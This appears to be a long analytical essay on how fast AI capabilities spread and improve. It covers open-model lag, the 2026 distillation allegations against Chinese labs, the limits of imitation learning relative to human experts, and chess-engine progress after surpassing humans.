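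The bottom row is hard to believe, and the data behind it don't cover two years. Only three of the thirteen lines do, and they fell 16-, 11- and 9-fold a year. The 9-fold line is probably the most reliable because it tracks a score of 20, just below GPT-4's 21.5. The other two also start with GPT-4, although weaker models would have reached those scores earlier. At 9-fold a year, the $100 million model would cost a little over $1 million two years later.

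The steepest line in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fell nearly 30,000-fold a year, on less than seven months of data. It begins with Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which used an unusually large amount of computation for its ability. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with roughly a tenth as much, a gap too large to attribute to one week of algorithmic progress. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argued in the comments that models like Grok 3 were driving the whole result. The author's rerun without Grok 3 and another suspect model lowered the weighted average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold, and Shah withdrew that objection.

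Shah raised other concerns. Newer models may score higher partly because their developers train for the tests, or because test questions have leaked into the training data. Reasoning models also shift some computation from training to use, where this method doesn't count it. Even so, he agreed that 3-fold was too low. Both forecast how much training computation a model would need in September 2026 to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, by then a year old. The author expected a twentieth of what DeepSeek's model used, and Shah expected about a thirteenth. Checking who was closer would require scores on the 2025 version of the index, because Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt it around harder tests.

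Other estimates fall between the extremes. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three of around 3- to 4-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that the true figure could be 10-fold or more, and that most of the gain might come from better training data. Davidson suspects something similar.

The 3-fold and 60-fold figures describe how the cost of an ability falls after somebody has reached it, whereas the frontier moves only when somebody reaches a new ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measured frontier progress by combining 38 tests into one scale. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. That gain includes the effect of much larger training runs, so it can't be converted directly into a saving in computation. Followers' costs can fall faster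 than leaders' methods improve, because followers can train on the leaders' outputs. In the toy model of AI progress, followers' falling costs are therefore evidence about the copying rate k, but only weak evidence about the frontier rate f.

### How far behind the followers are

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, compared with about three months in its October 2025 estimate. More recent results on particular skills show a longer delay. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly in September 2026, and six to seven months in cyber security in October. In August the UK government's AI safety institute had put the cyber lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis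 finds* (2026).

Well-known public tests probably make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests whose questions anyone can download, but by eight to ten months on private ones. A follower can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, much more easily than it can match a leader at everything.

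The lag also measures how long ago some closed model first reached the follower's score, not how far the follower is behind the current leader. In June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier, according to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was already nine points ahead. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes the same pattern since 2023, in which open models catch up with one leading model and then the leaders release a better one.

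How much less computation it takes to copy a leading model depends heavily on which leader is used for comparison. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scores about as well as GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, but took about 11 times less training computation than GPT-5 and about 86 times less than Grok 4. Epoch AI labels its estimates for both leaders speculative. Most of the difference between 11 and 86 comes from how inefficiently xAI trained Grok 4, and has little to do with what Moonshot saved by copying.

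### The distillation allegations of 2026

Some of the copying may have broken the leaders' rules. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of secretly distilling Claude, which it does not sell in China. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek made over 150,000 of the exchanges, Moonshot 3.4 million and MiniMax 13 million. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from industry partners. It caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

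The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the copying helped. Epoch AI, following the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, assumes about 10,000 tokens per exchange, which would give MiniMax around 100 billion tokens. Lambert thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. By the same assumption, DeepSeek collected about 1.5 billion tokens, less than half of the roughly 4 billion it used to make small versions of its own R1 model. Those tokens probably account for little of what DeepSeek's models can do, though scores from an examiner may be more useful per token than written answers. Anthropic also has a stake in this, since it supports limits on selling advanced chips to China and presents the campaigns as a reason to keep them.

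In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of using large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5 to build its new model, Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that the company must have set a world record by training a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). The Chinese side rejected the accusation and said the country's AI sector had made its progress independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*). Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence, and some also pointed to K3's technical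 innovations.

Xia's reply is a good argument against Moonshot having built K3 from Fable's outputs alone, but it doesn't rule out a smaller contribution. A company can add distilled data late in training, and MiniMax's quick switch suggests that followers are prepared to do so. The timeline is also looser than Xia implied, because the June comparison of open and closed models already included a score for Fable 5, so at least some testers had access before July. Neither side has published evidence that would settle the question. At the end of September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

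Models can also pick up traces of one another by accident. Testers found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu give this finding little weight because the model may have learned to do so from AI-written text on the web.

### Where copying a model stops

Early attempts at distillation produced disappointing results. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and co-authors trained weaker open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first judged the results about as good as ChatGPT's. More targeted tests showed that the models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but had hardly improved at tasks the training examples did not cover. Gudibande and co-authors concluded that improving the underlying model was the better route.

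Since then, followers have started from much stronger base models and trained on far more data, including the teacher's worked reasoning, whereas the 2023 study used mostly finished answers. That study used at most 150 million tokens of imitation data, compared with about 4 billion for the small versions of R1. Those small models gained real ability, although the smallest gained much less. The table, from Epoch AI, gives their scores on two sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME and MATH) and one of graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Size means the number of weights the model uses for each token.

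| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

A student model 4% the size of its teacher keeps most of the teacher's score on MATH, but on GPQA it scores not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Someone who tested it only on MATH would greatly overestimate how much it had learned.

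None of the students matches its teacher on any of the three tests, but overtaking is still possible. On the 35 tests whose results Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). If the allegations are right, Fable 5 was K3's teacher, so a follower has passed its teacher on some tests. However, Moonshot chose the tests, and distillation alone didn't produce those wins, because K3 is also a very large model with its own innovations.

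Epoch AI expects a follower to overtake the leaders only by finding better methods itself. Distillation and borrowed ideas mainly help it catch up, though a company that has caught up is better placed to go further. Lambert doubts that distillation alone can teach a model to reason well across many kinds of task, because this typically takes large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. Leaders can also make copying harder by not releasing their strongest models.

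### Copying a model and copying a person

Human experts are much less convenient teachers than AI models. An expert who wrote ten careful answers a day, 250 days a year, would need 5,200 years to produce MiniMax's 13 million. A model can produce them in a few months, and the follower can keep asking new questions about whatever its student still gets wrong. It can also ask for twenty versions of the same answer, or have the teacher mark every attempt the student makes. When the teachers are people, developers mostly have to use existing writing, which tends to record finished work and leave out the thinking that led to it.

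Open-weight developers' savings are therefore probably larger than what a model gains by learning a skill from hired experts. The comparison is less clear for skills that people have written about at length, because the text already exists and costs developers very little. Either way, the figures for followers can't be applied directly to learning from people, because they also include cheaper chips and better algorithms, which would keep helping AI after it had nobody left to copy.

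OpenAI's accounts are also a poor guide to progress beyond human level. In 2024 it spent about nine dollars on other research computing for every dollar on final training, but most of its models were still worse than the best experts and could learn a lot from them. That money went toward getting ahead of other AI companies, and surpassing people could cost more or less.

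## Why can imitation reach human competence quickly, and where does it stop?

Imitation learning scores the student only on how much probability it gave to what the teacher did, regardless of whether the teacher was right. This is true whether the teacher is a person or another model.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and 60% of the people who wrote about it chose the correct one. For each of their answers, the model receives a training penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to that answer. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 60% has an average penalty of 0.67. A model that gives it 99% has an average penalty of 1.85, because the penalty is large for every writer who got the question wrong. Training therefore pushes the more accurate model back towards 60%, where the penalty is lowest and the model makes the writers' mistakes exactly as often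 as they did. According to *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025), the standard method for training robots on human demonstrations also makes them copy the demonstrators' errors.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Transcendence*. If several experts answer the same kinds of question, a perfect imitator that draws its answers from the probabilities it has learned performs at the experts' average, so it can't outperform the best of them.

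Maia-2 is a chess program trained to predict the move that a player of a given Elo rating would make, blunders included. Elo ratings measure playing strength. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to play like a weak player but finds the best move when set to play like a strong one. At the lowest settings, it chose the best move in 14.4% of these positions. When they retrained only the network's last layer, which turns its internal calculations into a choice of move, the figure rose to 82.8%. The network represented much the same facts about the board at every setting, so it played badly despite having the knowledge to play well. But the retraining used moves that Maia-2 already chose at its highest setting, so it recovered only the strongest play the program had learned from people.

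### Why copying is fast

A learner who copies gets much more information from each example than one who learns by trial and error. If the winner of a chess game makes 40 moves, a program that imitates the winner learns what to play in 40 positions. A program that plays its own 40-move game and learns only the result gets one piece of information, and has to work out which moves led to that result. Text is just as informative, because a language model can compare its guess for each word in a book with the actual word.

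Zhang and colleagues trained chess models on written records of games, one character at a time. The models never saw a board and weren't told the rules, but they still learned to play a reasonable game. They needed a vast number of examples, and the database behind them held about a billion games, far more than any human needs. Imitation is fast because people have already produced so many examples and developers can feed them in quickly. The model may still learn little from each one by human standards.

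### Beating the teachers by averaging

Imitators can still do better than the people they copy, for example by giving the majority's answer. Suppose 11 people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right if at least six of them are, which happens about 75% of the time. With 101 people, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

This works only if people make different mistakes. Suppose instead that everyone gets the same fifth of the questions wrong, and that each person is right 75% of the time on the rest. Each person is still right on 60% of questions overall, but the vote can't be right on more than 80%, however many people take part.

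| Number of people voting | Everyone errs independently | One question in five fools everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 77% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% |

The shared misconception doesn't lower the accuracy of an 11-person vote, because people do better on the remaining questions. But accuracy can't exceed 80%, however many people vote. When most people are wrong, voting makes things worse. If 11 people are each right 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question, their majority is right only 25% of the time.

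A language model can give the result of such a vote without anyone polling people again. Developers can lower its temperature, a setting that controls how often it gives something other than its most likely answer. Near zero, it almost always gives the most likely answer, which after imitation training is the one most people gave. The model that had learned to split its answers 60–40 would then answer that question correctly almost every time.

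Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess games from the website Lichess. They trained three models, one only on players rated up to 1000, one on players up to 1300 and one on players up to 1500, and had each play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three low strength levels. With the temperature close to zero, the first two models reached a rating of about 1500, well above any player in their training data. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions, as one would expect if weak players play sensibly until they make a serious blunder and different players blunder in different places.

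The third model did not exceed a rating of 1500. Zhang and colleagues think that a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player is not an error-prone 2000-rated one. Stronger players' moves also varied less, so the vote had less to correct. This is a small experiment at a level far below expert chess, but it suggests that averaging helps less as the teachers improve. Zhang and colleagues also caution that removing errors does not show that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

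### Combining skills, choosing teachers and thinking longer

An imitator can also take each answer from whoever knows most about the subject. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They invented a world of people, places and facts, then trained a small language model on paragraphs about it written by simulated experts who knew parts of it.

When each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and made different errors about the rest, a model that learned from 100 experts answered over 80% of questions correctly. Because the wrong answers were scattered, the right answer only had to be the most common one, not the majority. When experts specialised, each knowing as little as 1% of the facts, the model could become almost perfect if there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew. Experts often do write mainly about what they know.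 Lawyers, for example, write more about law than other people do. The condition fails on topics where the people who write most are the least accurate, and *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* gives conspiracy theories as an example.

The harder test required the model to combine facts that no single expert knew together. For example, a question might ask where a person's mother was born when one expert knew who the mother was and another knew her birthplace. The model scored 34%, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule, and over 60% when it could write out the intermediate step. It could therefore give answers that none of its teachers had, although the facts it combined all came from them. Abreu and colleagues leave out what they call "skill discovery", which frontier expansion would need.

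Some human writing records both the world and people's beliefs about it. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* imagines a model trained on centuries of astronomical observations that contain a cycle nobody has noticed. If asked whether such a cycle exists, the model would say no, as an astronomer would, but it might still use the cycle to complete a new log entry correctly. Human understanding doesn't limit that prediction in the same way, because the model is trained to match what was observed in the sky. The 2023 essay presents this as a possibility and reports finding no clear case of a language model doing it.

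Developers can also make a model imitate the best people in its training data. With the chess model Maia-2, they set the player rating to the top of the scale. With a language model, they can ask for the answer a leading specialist would give, or train only on good examples. These methods bring the typical answer closer to the best one in the data, but they cannot supply examples that the data lack.

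Extra time when answering also helps because a model can work through a problem at length, try several approaches and compare them. A person writing a forum answer may spend only five minutes on it, so the model's answer may be better than the ones it learned from. But 11 attempts from the same model share its misconceptions, so a vote among them is likely to give results like those in the right-hand column of the table. Voting removes slips but leaves consistent errors, unless an outside test, such as an automatic check, can show which attempt succeeded.

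### Quantity, quality and coverage

How far an imitator can get therefore depends on its data, and in the Forethought essay Tom Davidson distinguishes three ways data can fall short. A shortage of quantity means the company needs more examples of a kind it already has, such as encyclopaedia articles. A shortage of quality means the examples show the right skill, but not done well enough. A shortage of coverage means a skill is missing altogether. For example, a company might have thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of anybody building one.

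The human-quality ceiling limits how good a set of human examples can be. Suppose a company has a million worked solutions to mathematics problems, with an invented average mark of 50 out of 100. Keeping only the best tenth might raise the average to 80, and keeping only the best hundredth might raise it to 92. But if the best solution anyone has written would get 95, filtering cannot raise the average above 95. Keeping only the best hundredth also discards 99% of the examples. The company can hire whoever wrote the best solution to write more, which replaces some of the lost examples at the same level of quality.

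Hiring people to write training answers can also narrow the knowledge a model uses. A model trained heavily on answers from a few hundred paid people learns to write as they do, and may use less of what it learned from obscure specialists elsewhere in its training data.

Davidson puts demonstrations by a skilled undergraduate below the ceiling and those by a future superintelligence above it. To get above it by demonstration, an AI system has to use a lot of scarce computing power thinking so that it can write examples better than any it has seen. He thinks some data above the ceiling already exists, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it.

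### Buying expertise

Companies now spend heavily to bring their data closer to the ceiling. One of the largest suppliers is Mercor, which began as a recruitment service and now pays professionals to write and grade training examples. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that build AI models, and about two-thirds, roughly $410 million, went to these professionals. In November investors valued Mercor at $20 billion, according to *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) by its chief executive, Brendan Foody.

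The work has become less like filling in forms. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, a 2026 feature on the Chinese site ifeng, describes a project in which several hundred people wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. One task took several hours. Nobody has an objective test for a good financial analysis or a good advertisement, so companies pay professionals to write down the standards they would apply. Recruiters have offered civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

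Companies also buy environments for reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people in this business for Epoch AI's newsletter, and most quoted $200 to $2,000 per task. A replica of a complicated program such as Slack might cost around $300,000, and exclusive use costs four or five times as much. In 2025 Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. Chinese companies buy from the same suppliers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms.

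These sums are still small compared with what AI companies spend on computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. AI companies could therefore spend much more on experts if money were the only obstacle.

Peter McIntyre, whose company builds environments, told Transformer that top red-teamers are in short supply, that expertise is scarce in many other fields too, and that anyone who tries to build environments too quickly will "just produce slop". A founder whom Barber and Denain interviewed disagreed, saying that finding experts isn't especially hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Both could be right about different levels of skill. Mercor's network has over five million members, of whom about 30,000 work in a given week, so competent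 professionals are available in large numbers, but top specialists are scarcer.

The supply of useful demonstrations also shrinks as models improve. If a model is as good as the median member of a profession with a million people, half a million of them can still show it something better than it can do. Once it matches the 99th percentile, only 10,000 can, and at the 99.99th percentile only 100, most of whom already have demanding jobs. This calculation treats skill as a single scale, and a weaker professional may still know something the model does not. Even so, useful demonstrations should become expensive well before they run out.

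### Skills that nobody writes down

Much human work leaves no ready-made record to buy. Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher who doubts a quick intelligence explosion, argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that most tasks leave behind descriptions and advice, but no record of the steps taken. Programming is the main exception, because the written code is the work itself. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, holds an enormous amount of it. "There is no Github for closing a Series B," Reed writes, referring to a start-up's second large round of investment. He compares training on descriptions to teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games.

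Imitation has a lower ceiling when the training text describes a skill but doesn't contain the skilled work itself. A model trained on advice about negotiation learns to predict that advice, so imitation can at best teach it to write like the best adviser. A negotiator's own skill might lie in noticing a pause or deciding when to stop talking, and she may never have put it into words, so a model that copied the published advice perfectly would still fall short of her. Published code is the programmer's finished work, so a model that copied the best of it perfectly would have that work, though not always the reasoning behind it.

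Some knowledge is also too local for anyone to have written about it. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls a biologist whose work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily learn this. Patel agreed about the single task, but thought it would not be worthwhile to build a separate training process for each laboratory's slides, and then for the next small task. A person learns such things on the job. Foody, whose company sells data to fill such gaps, similarly distinguishes how a task gets done from how one particular company does it.

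Recording people at work would turn unwritten skill into data. Davidson calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras, AI companies would have about 300 years of recorded work in that job within four months. McIntyre thinks such recordings are probably too unstructured for current training methods.

Unwritten knowledge can sometimes help a model surpass people once somebody has captured it, because people often recognise good work that they could not produce. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* cites an experiment in which a model trained on people's ratings of summaries wrote summaries that people preferred to human ones 70% of the time. It warns that the human summarisers may not have been aiming at the standard the raters used. Even so, the gap between what experts can judge and what they can do, at least in some fields, explains why companies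 pay for grading standards as well as model answers.

### A ceiling with an uneven height

Davidson admits that the human-quality ceiling is a vague concept, and there is no single moment when a model crosses it. For some tasks, human level is the limit by definition. For example, a sentence means what competent readers take it to mean, so a model can be more consistent than any one reader but can't discover that all of them are wrong. Arithmetic has no such limit, and machines surpassed people at it centuries ago.

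A model can also be above human level in one part of a profession and below it in another. Reed notes that AI could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without coming close to practising law. A researcher told Barber and Denain that several programs may pass the same tests even though some are much better designed. A model might therefore surpass most programmers at making code work while still learning from them how to organise it.

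Nobody has measured most of this unevenness. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 collections of AI tests to American jobs and found that only 208 of 923 occupations had even one task with at least five test questions. These included 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Mercor sells such tests, and the map doesn't directly measure training data. But without tests, neither a company nor its critics can easily tell how far a model is from the best people.

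If imitation reaches its limits at different times in different skills, growth in a general index of AI ability would slow gradually. Suppose ten equally important skills each improve by 5 points a year through imitation and reach their limits one year apart. The average gain from imitation then falls by half a point each year for ten years, instead of dropping from 5 points to zero at once. But a model may remain unable to do a job that needs all ten skills until the last of them is good enough.

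Davidson notes a weakness in his own argument. In many fields, the best training data have been approaching the ceiling for some time. If progress in those fields has not slowed, which he considers plausible, the difficulty of getting past human examples is probably small.

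## How fast did chess programs improve after they beat the best humans?

Chess has the longest good record of machines catching up with and then passing the best people at a mental skill. Programs have played since the 1950s, testers have rated them against one another since 1984, and the strongest program passed every human player about twenty years ago. If progress gets harder at human level, the ratings should flatten there.

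### What a rating gap predicts

On the Elo scale only differences matter. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player should score, on average,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, or 64 points from 100 games. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91, which is ten times what the weaker player scores.

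Testers run the formula backwards to calculate ratings from results. *Useful data*, a collection of tests on the leading free chess program, Stockfish, reports a 1,000-game match between a copy running on eight processor threads and a copy running on one. The eight-thread copy won 476 games, lost 3 and drew 521, which gave it 73.7% of the points and made it about 179 Elo stronger.

### Forty-nine years from beginner to champion

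The usual dates for computer chess come from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress. Its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) rates a beginner at about 800 and the best human ever at 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. A program from 1957 played at around 800, although that figure comes from a diagram whose sources nobody has found. In 2006 a program called Rybka reached 2902, above Garry Kasparov's 2851, then the human record. Programs therefore took about 49 years to go from beginner level to beating the human record.

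The same page puts the time from superhuman level to the strongest program of 2020, rated 3558, at about 11 years. Its own dates for the two are 2006 and 2020, so 14 years is the better figure. Programs gained about 43 rating points a year before reaching the champion's level and about 47 a year in the 14 years after passing it.

IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in 1997, but six games are too few to show which player is stronger, and Deep Blue was a supercomputer built for chess. The best program for an ordinary computer that year was rated 2418, more than 400 points below Kasparov. Many people would still date the crossing to 1997, which would shorten the climb to the level of the best humans to 40 years.

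### The yearly gain, period by period

The most useful long series of ratings comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which played programs against each other at tournament speed on standard computers from 1984 to 2023. The table shows the rating of its top program at the end of each year.

| Period | Top rating at start and end | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–1997 | 1631 → 2418 | 61 |
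| 1997–2010 | 2418 → 3227 | 62 |
| 2010–2020 | 3227 → 3573 | 35 |
| 2020–2023 | 3573 → 3586 | 4 |

The widely used chart in Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) draws on the same list, so it is not independent evidence. Its figures up to 2019 were copied by hand from a video.

The trend has no break at the human champion's level. Chess programs gained an average of 58 rating points a year in the 22 years before they passed the champion in 2006, and 48 a year in the 14 years after. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats the ratings from 1984 to 2018 as a straight line, with one notable jump in 2008 worth about four years of ordinary progress.

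However, ratings stalled soon after programs passed the best humans. The top rating was 3238 in 2008 and 3221 in 2012. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) described decades of steady improvement, then a large jump, then no progress. By 2020 the top rating had risen another 350 points, so the four-year stall was not proof of a barrier slightly above human level.

In the last row of the table, progress almost stops about 700 points above the best human. Draws explain much of this slowdown.

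### How much came from faster computers?

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, so a faster computer lets it look further. Levy and Newborn, whose work Grace reviews, estimated that searching one level deeper took a sixfold increase in speed. In the 1970s Ken Thompson had versions of his program Belle play each other at different depths and found that each extra level added about 200 rating points up to a rating of 2000, and less above that.

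The SSDF results reflect both better programs and better computers, and the two effects are hard to separate in the 2008 jump. The top rating rose 303 points that year, when the testers introduced a much faster machine at about the same time as a new version of Rybka took the lead. Grace notes that the average program on the list gained 120 points, so perhaps 180 of the 303 came from Rybka itself.

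A cleaner method is to compare leading programs over periods when the hardware did not change. Stockfish's own tests also control for hardware, since successive versions play each other on equal machines. In the table, the gains for versions 7 to 15 depend on the starting positions the testers chose, and the final row adds up the largest gains the developers announced for each release.

| Test on unchanged hardware | Years | Gain | Gain per year |
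|---|---|---|---|
| SSDF, Athlon computer | 2001–2007 | 226 | 38 |
| SSDF, Q6600 computer | 2008–2016 | 128 | 16 |
| SSDF, Ryzen computer | 2017–2021 | 172 | 43 |
| Stockfish 7 to 11 | 2016–2020 | 207–242 | 50–60 |
| Stockfish 11 to 15 | 2020–2022 | 348–419 | 155–185 |
| Stockfish 15 to 19 | 2022–2026 | up to 186 | up to 42 |

Software improvements alone therefore added rating points in every period, and did so fastest from 2020 to 2022, long after programs had surpassed the best humans. Stockfish's figures are higher than SSDF's partly because its developers use very fast games, which produce fewer draws, and because a program tends to beat its own predecessor by more than it beats unrelated rivals.

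*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* ran Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, at the speed of older computers. On a 1997 home computer, it would have played at about Kasparov's level, which home computers running the programs of their day did not reach until about 2006. Better software would therefore have added roughly 430 points on 1997 hardware, nearly half of the 948 points that the top programs on the SSDF list gained between 1997 and 2016. That share is rough because the two rating scales don't match exactly, but it agrees with Grace's broader finding, as reported by AI Impacts, that better algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware in the fields she studied.

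The same experiment shows how quickly the returns to computing power diminish. Halving Stockfish 8's computing power four times, starting from 17.5 million positions per move, lowered its rating by only 97 points in total. The last four halvings, which took it down to about 4,000 positions, lowered its rating by 899 points. Steady rating gains therefore required exponential growth in computing power. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022), a study of chess and four other uses of computing, found that designers had paid to increase computing power even faster than hardware improved.

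### From hand-written rules to neural networks

Until 2020 the strongest conventional programs combined a search procedure with an evaluation function written by programmers. The search worked through sequences of moves, and the function scored the position at the end of each one. The function might count a pawn as 1 and a knight as 3, then add something for a safe king.

Much of the improvement came from searching fewer useless lines. To look 49 levels ahead from the opening position, Stockfish 10 has to examine about 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17. Stockfish's developers find such improvements with Fishtest, a system that uses volunteers' computers to play a proposed version against the current one. A test typically takes tens of thousands of games, because a gain of one or two rating points does not show up in fewer. Open code also helped competitors. Robert Houdart, who wrote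 the leading program of 2013, credited much of its strength to ideas from open programs, though Grace found no general acceleration in the ratings that she could attribute to sharing.

In December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which was given the rules of chess but no human games, opening theory or hand-written evaluation. It started by playing at random and learned by playing against itself on thousands of specialised chips. It overtook Stockfish 8 after about four hours. After nine hours of training, it played Stockfish 8 in a 100-game match, winning 28 games, drawing 72 and losing none. Its 64% score corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points.

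Critics objected that Stockfish had been handicapped by too little memory and a fixed minute per move. DeepMind then published a 1,000-game match under more normal conditions, in which AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, a lead of about 50 points. By early 2020 Stockfish 11, which still used a hand-written evaluation, was 150 points stronger than the version that had lost the first match. AlphaZero's advance over the best conventional program was therefore equal to about two years of ordinary progress. It was remarkable because AlphaZero had started with only the rules of chess.

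Later in 2020, Stockfish began evaluating positions with a small neural network that runs quickly on an ordinary processor. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, reported a gain of about 130 points, and of 170 or more in very fast games. The developers removed the last of the hand-written evaluation in Stockfish 16.1.

Chess programs had no stronger human left to copy, but they could still copy each other, which matters for the catch-up argument. The developers of Stockfish 18 trained its networks by distillation, using more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, an open project that follows AlphaZero's method. Stockfish 19 also relies on Leela's judgements. Stockfish regularly beats Leela because it searches far more positions. Leela had no stronger teacher and learned through self-play. People now copy the programs, and the human record is probably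 higher than it would have been without them. Carlsen has called AlphaZero his hero.

### What the ratings hide

Chess programs are rated by their games against other programs, and the link between those ratings and human ratings is weak. SSDF calibrated its list with games against people in 2000, when people could still compete with programs. Under the Elo formula, the best human would now score less than 2 points in 100 games against a program rated 700 points higher, mostly through draws. Stockfish's developers say it has become almost impossible to rate the program on the human scale, because a person would have to play it long enough to get at least a few draws and wins. Pohl (2026), who tests chess programs, has renamed his scale "Celo", for computer Elo, to stop people comparing it with human ratings.

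Ratings from different lists can't be compared either, so only changes within one list mean much. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 points on one list and 3829 on another. Both lists cover variants of chess that shuffle the starting pieces, but they use different positions and opponents.

Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11, on a four-core processor, could match the human champion with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time. Every major release since has been stronger.

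Draws cause the opposite problem by making large improvements look small. If a strong program draws nine games out of ten against a perfect opponent and loses the tenth, the perfect player scores 55%, a lead of only 35 rating points. Frederic Friedel, who co-founded the chess software company ChessBase, thinks that chess is a draw with best play and that ratings will therefore stop near 4000 (Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*). That number is a guess, and one reader who commented on his article put the limit between 3700 and 3800, but his reasoning is sound if chess is a draw.

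Stockfish's comparison of versions 14 and 17 shows the compression. The testers played the games in pairs, with the versions swapping colours in each opening. Starting from balanced positions, with a minute per side plus a little extra per move, version 17 won about 13,500 pairs and lost 131. But 62% of the pairs were tied, and the rating gain was only 72 points. When the testers used lopsided openings, which are harder to draw, the gain was 164 points.

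The developers therefore also measure how much more time the older version needs to match the newer one. It needed about six times as much in short games and about sixteen times as much in longer ones. The two versions are roughly three years apart, so the computing power needed for a given strength halved every ten to fifteen months, while SSDF's top rating barely moved. Much of the flattening at the end of the SSDF series looks like a limit of the measure.

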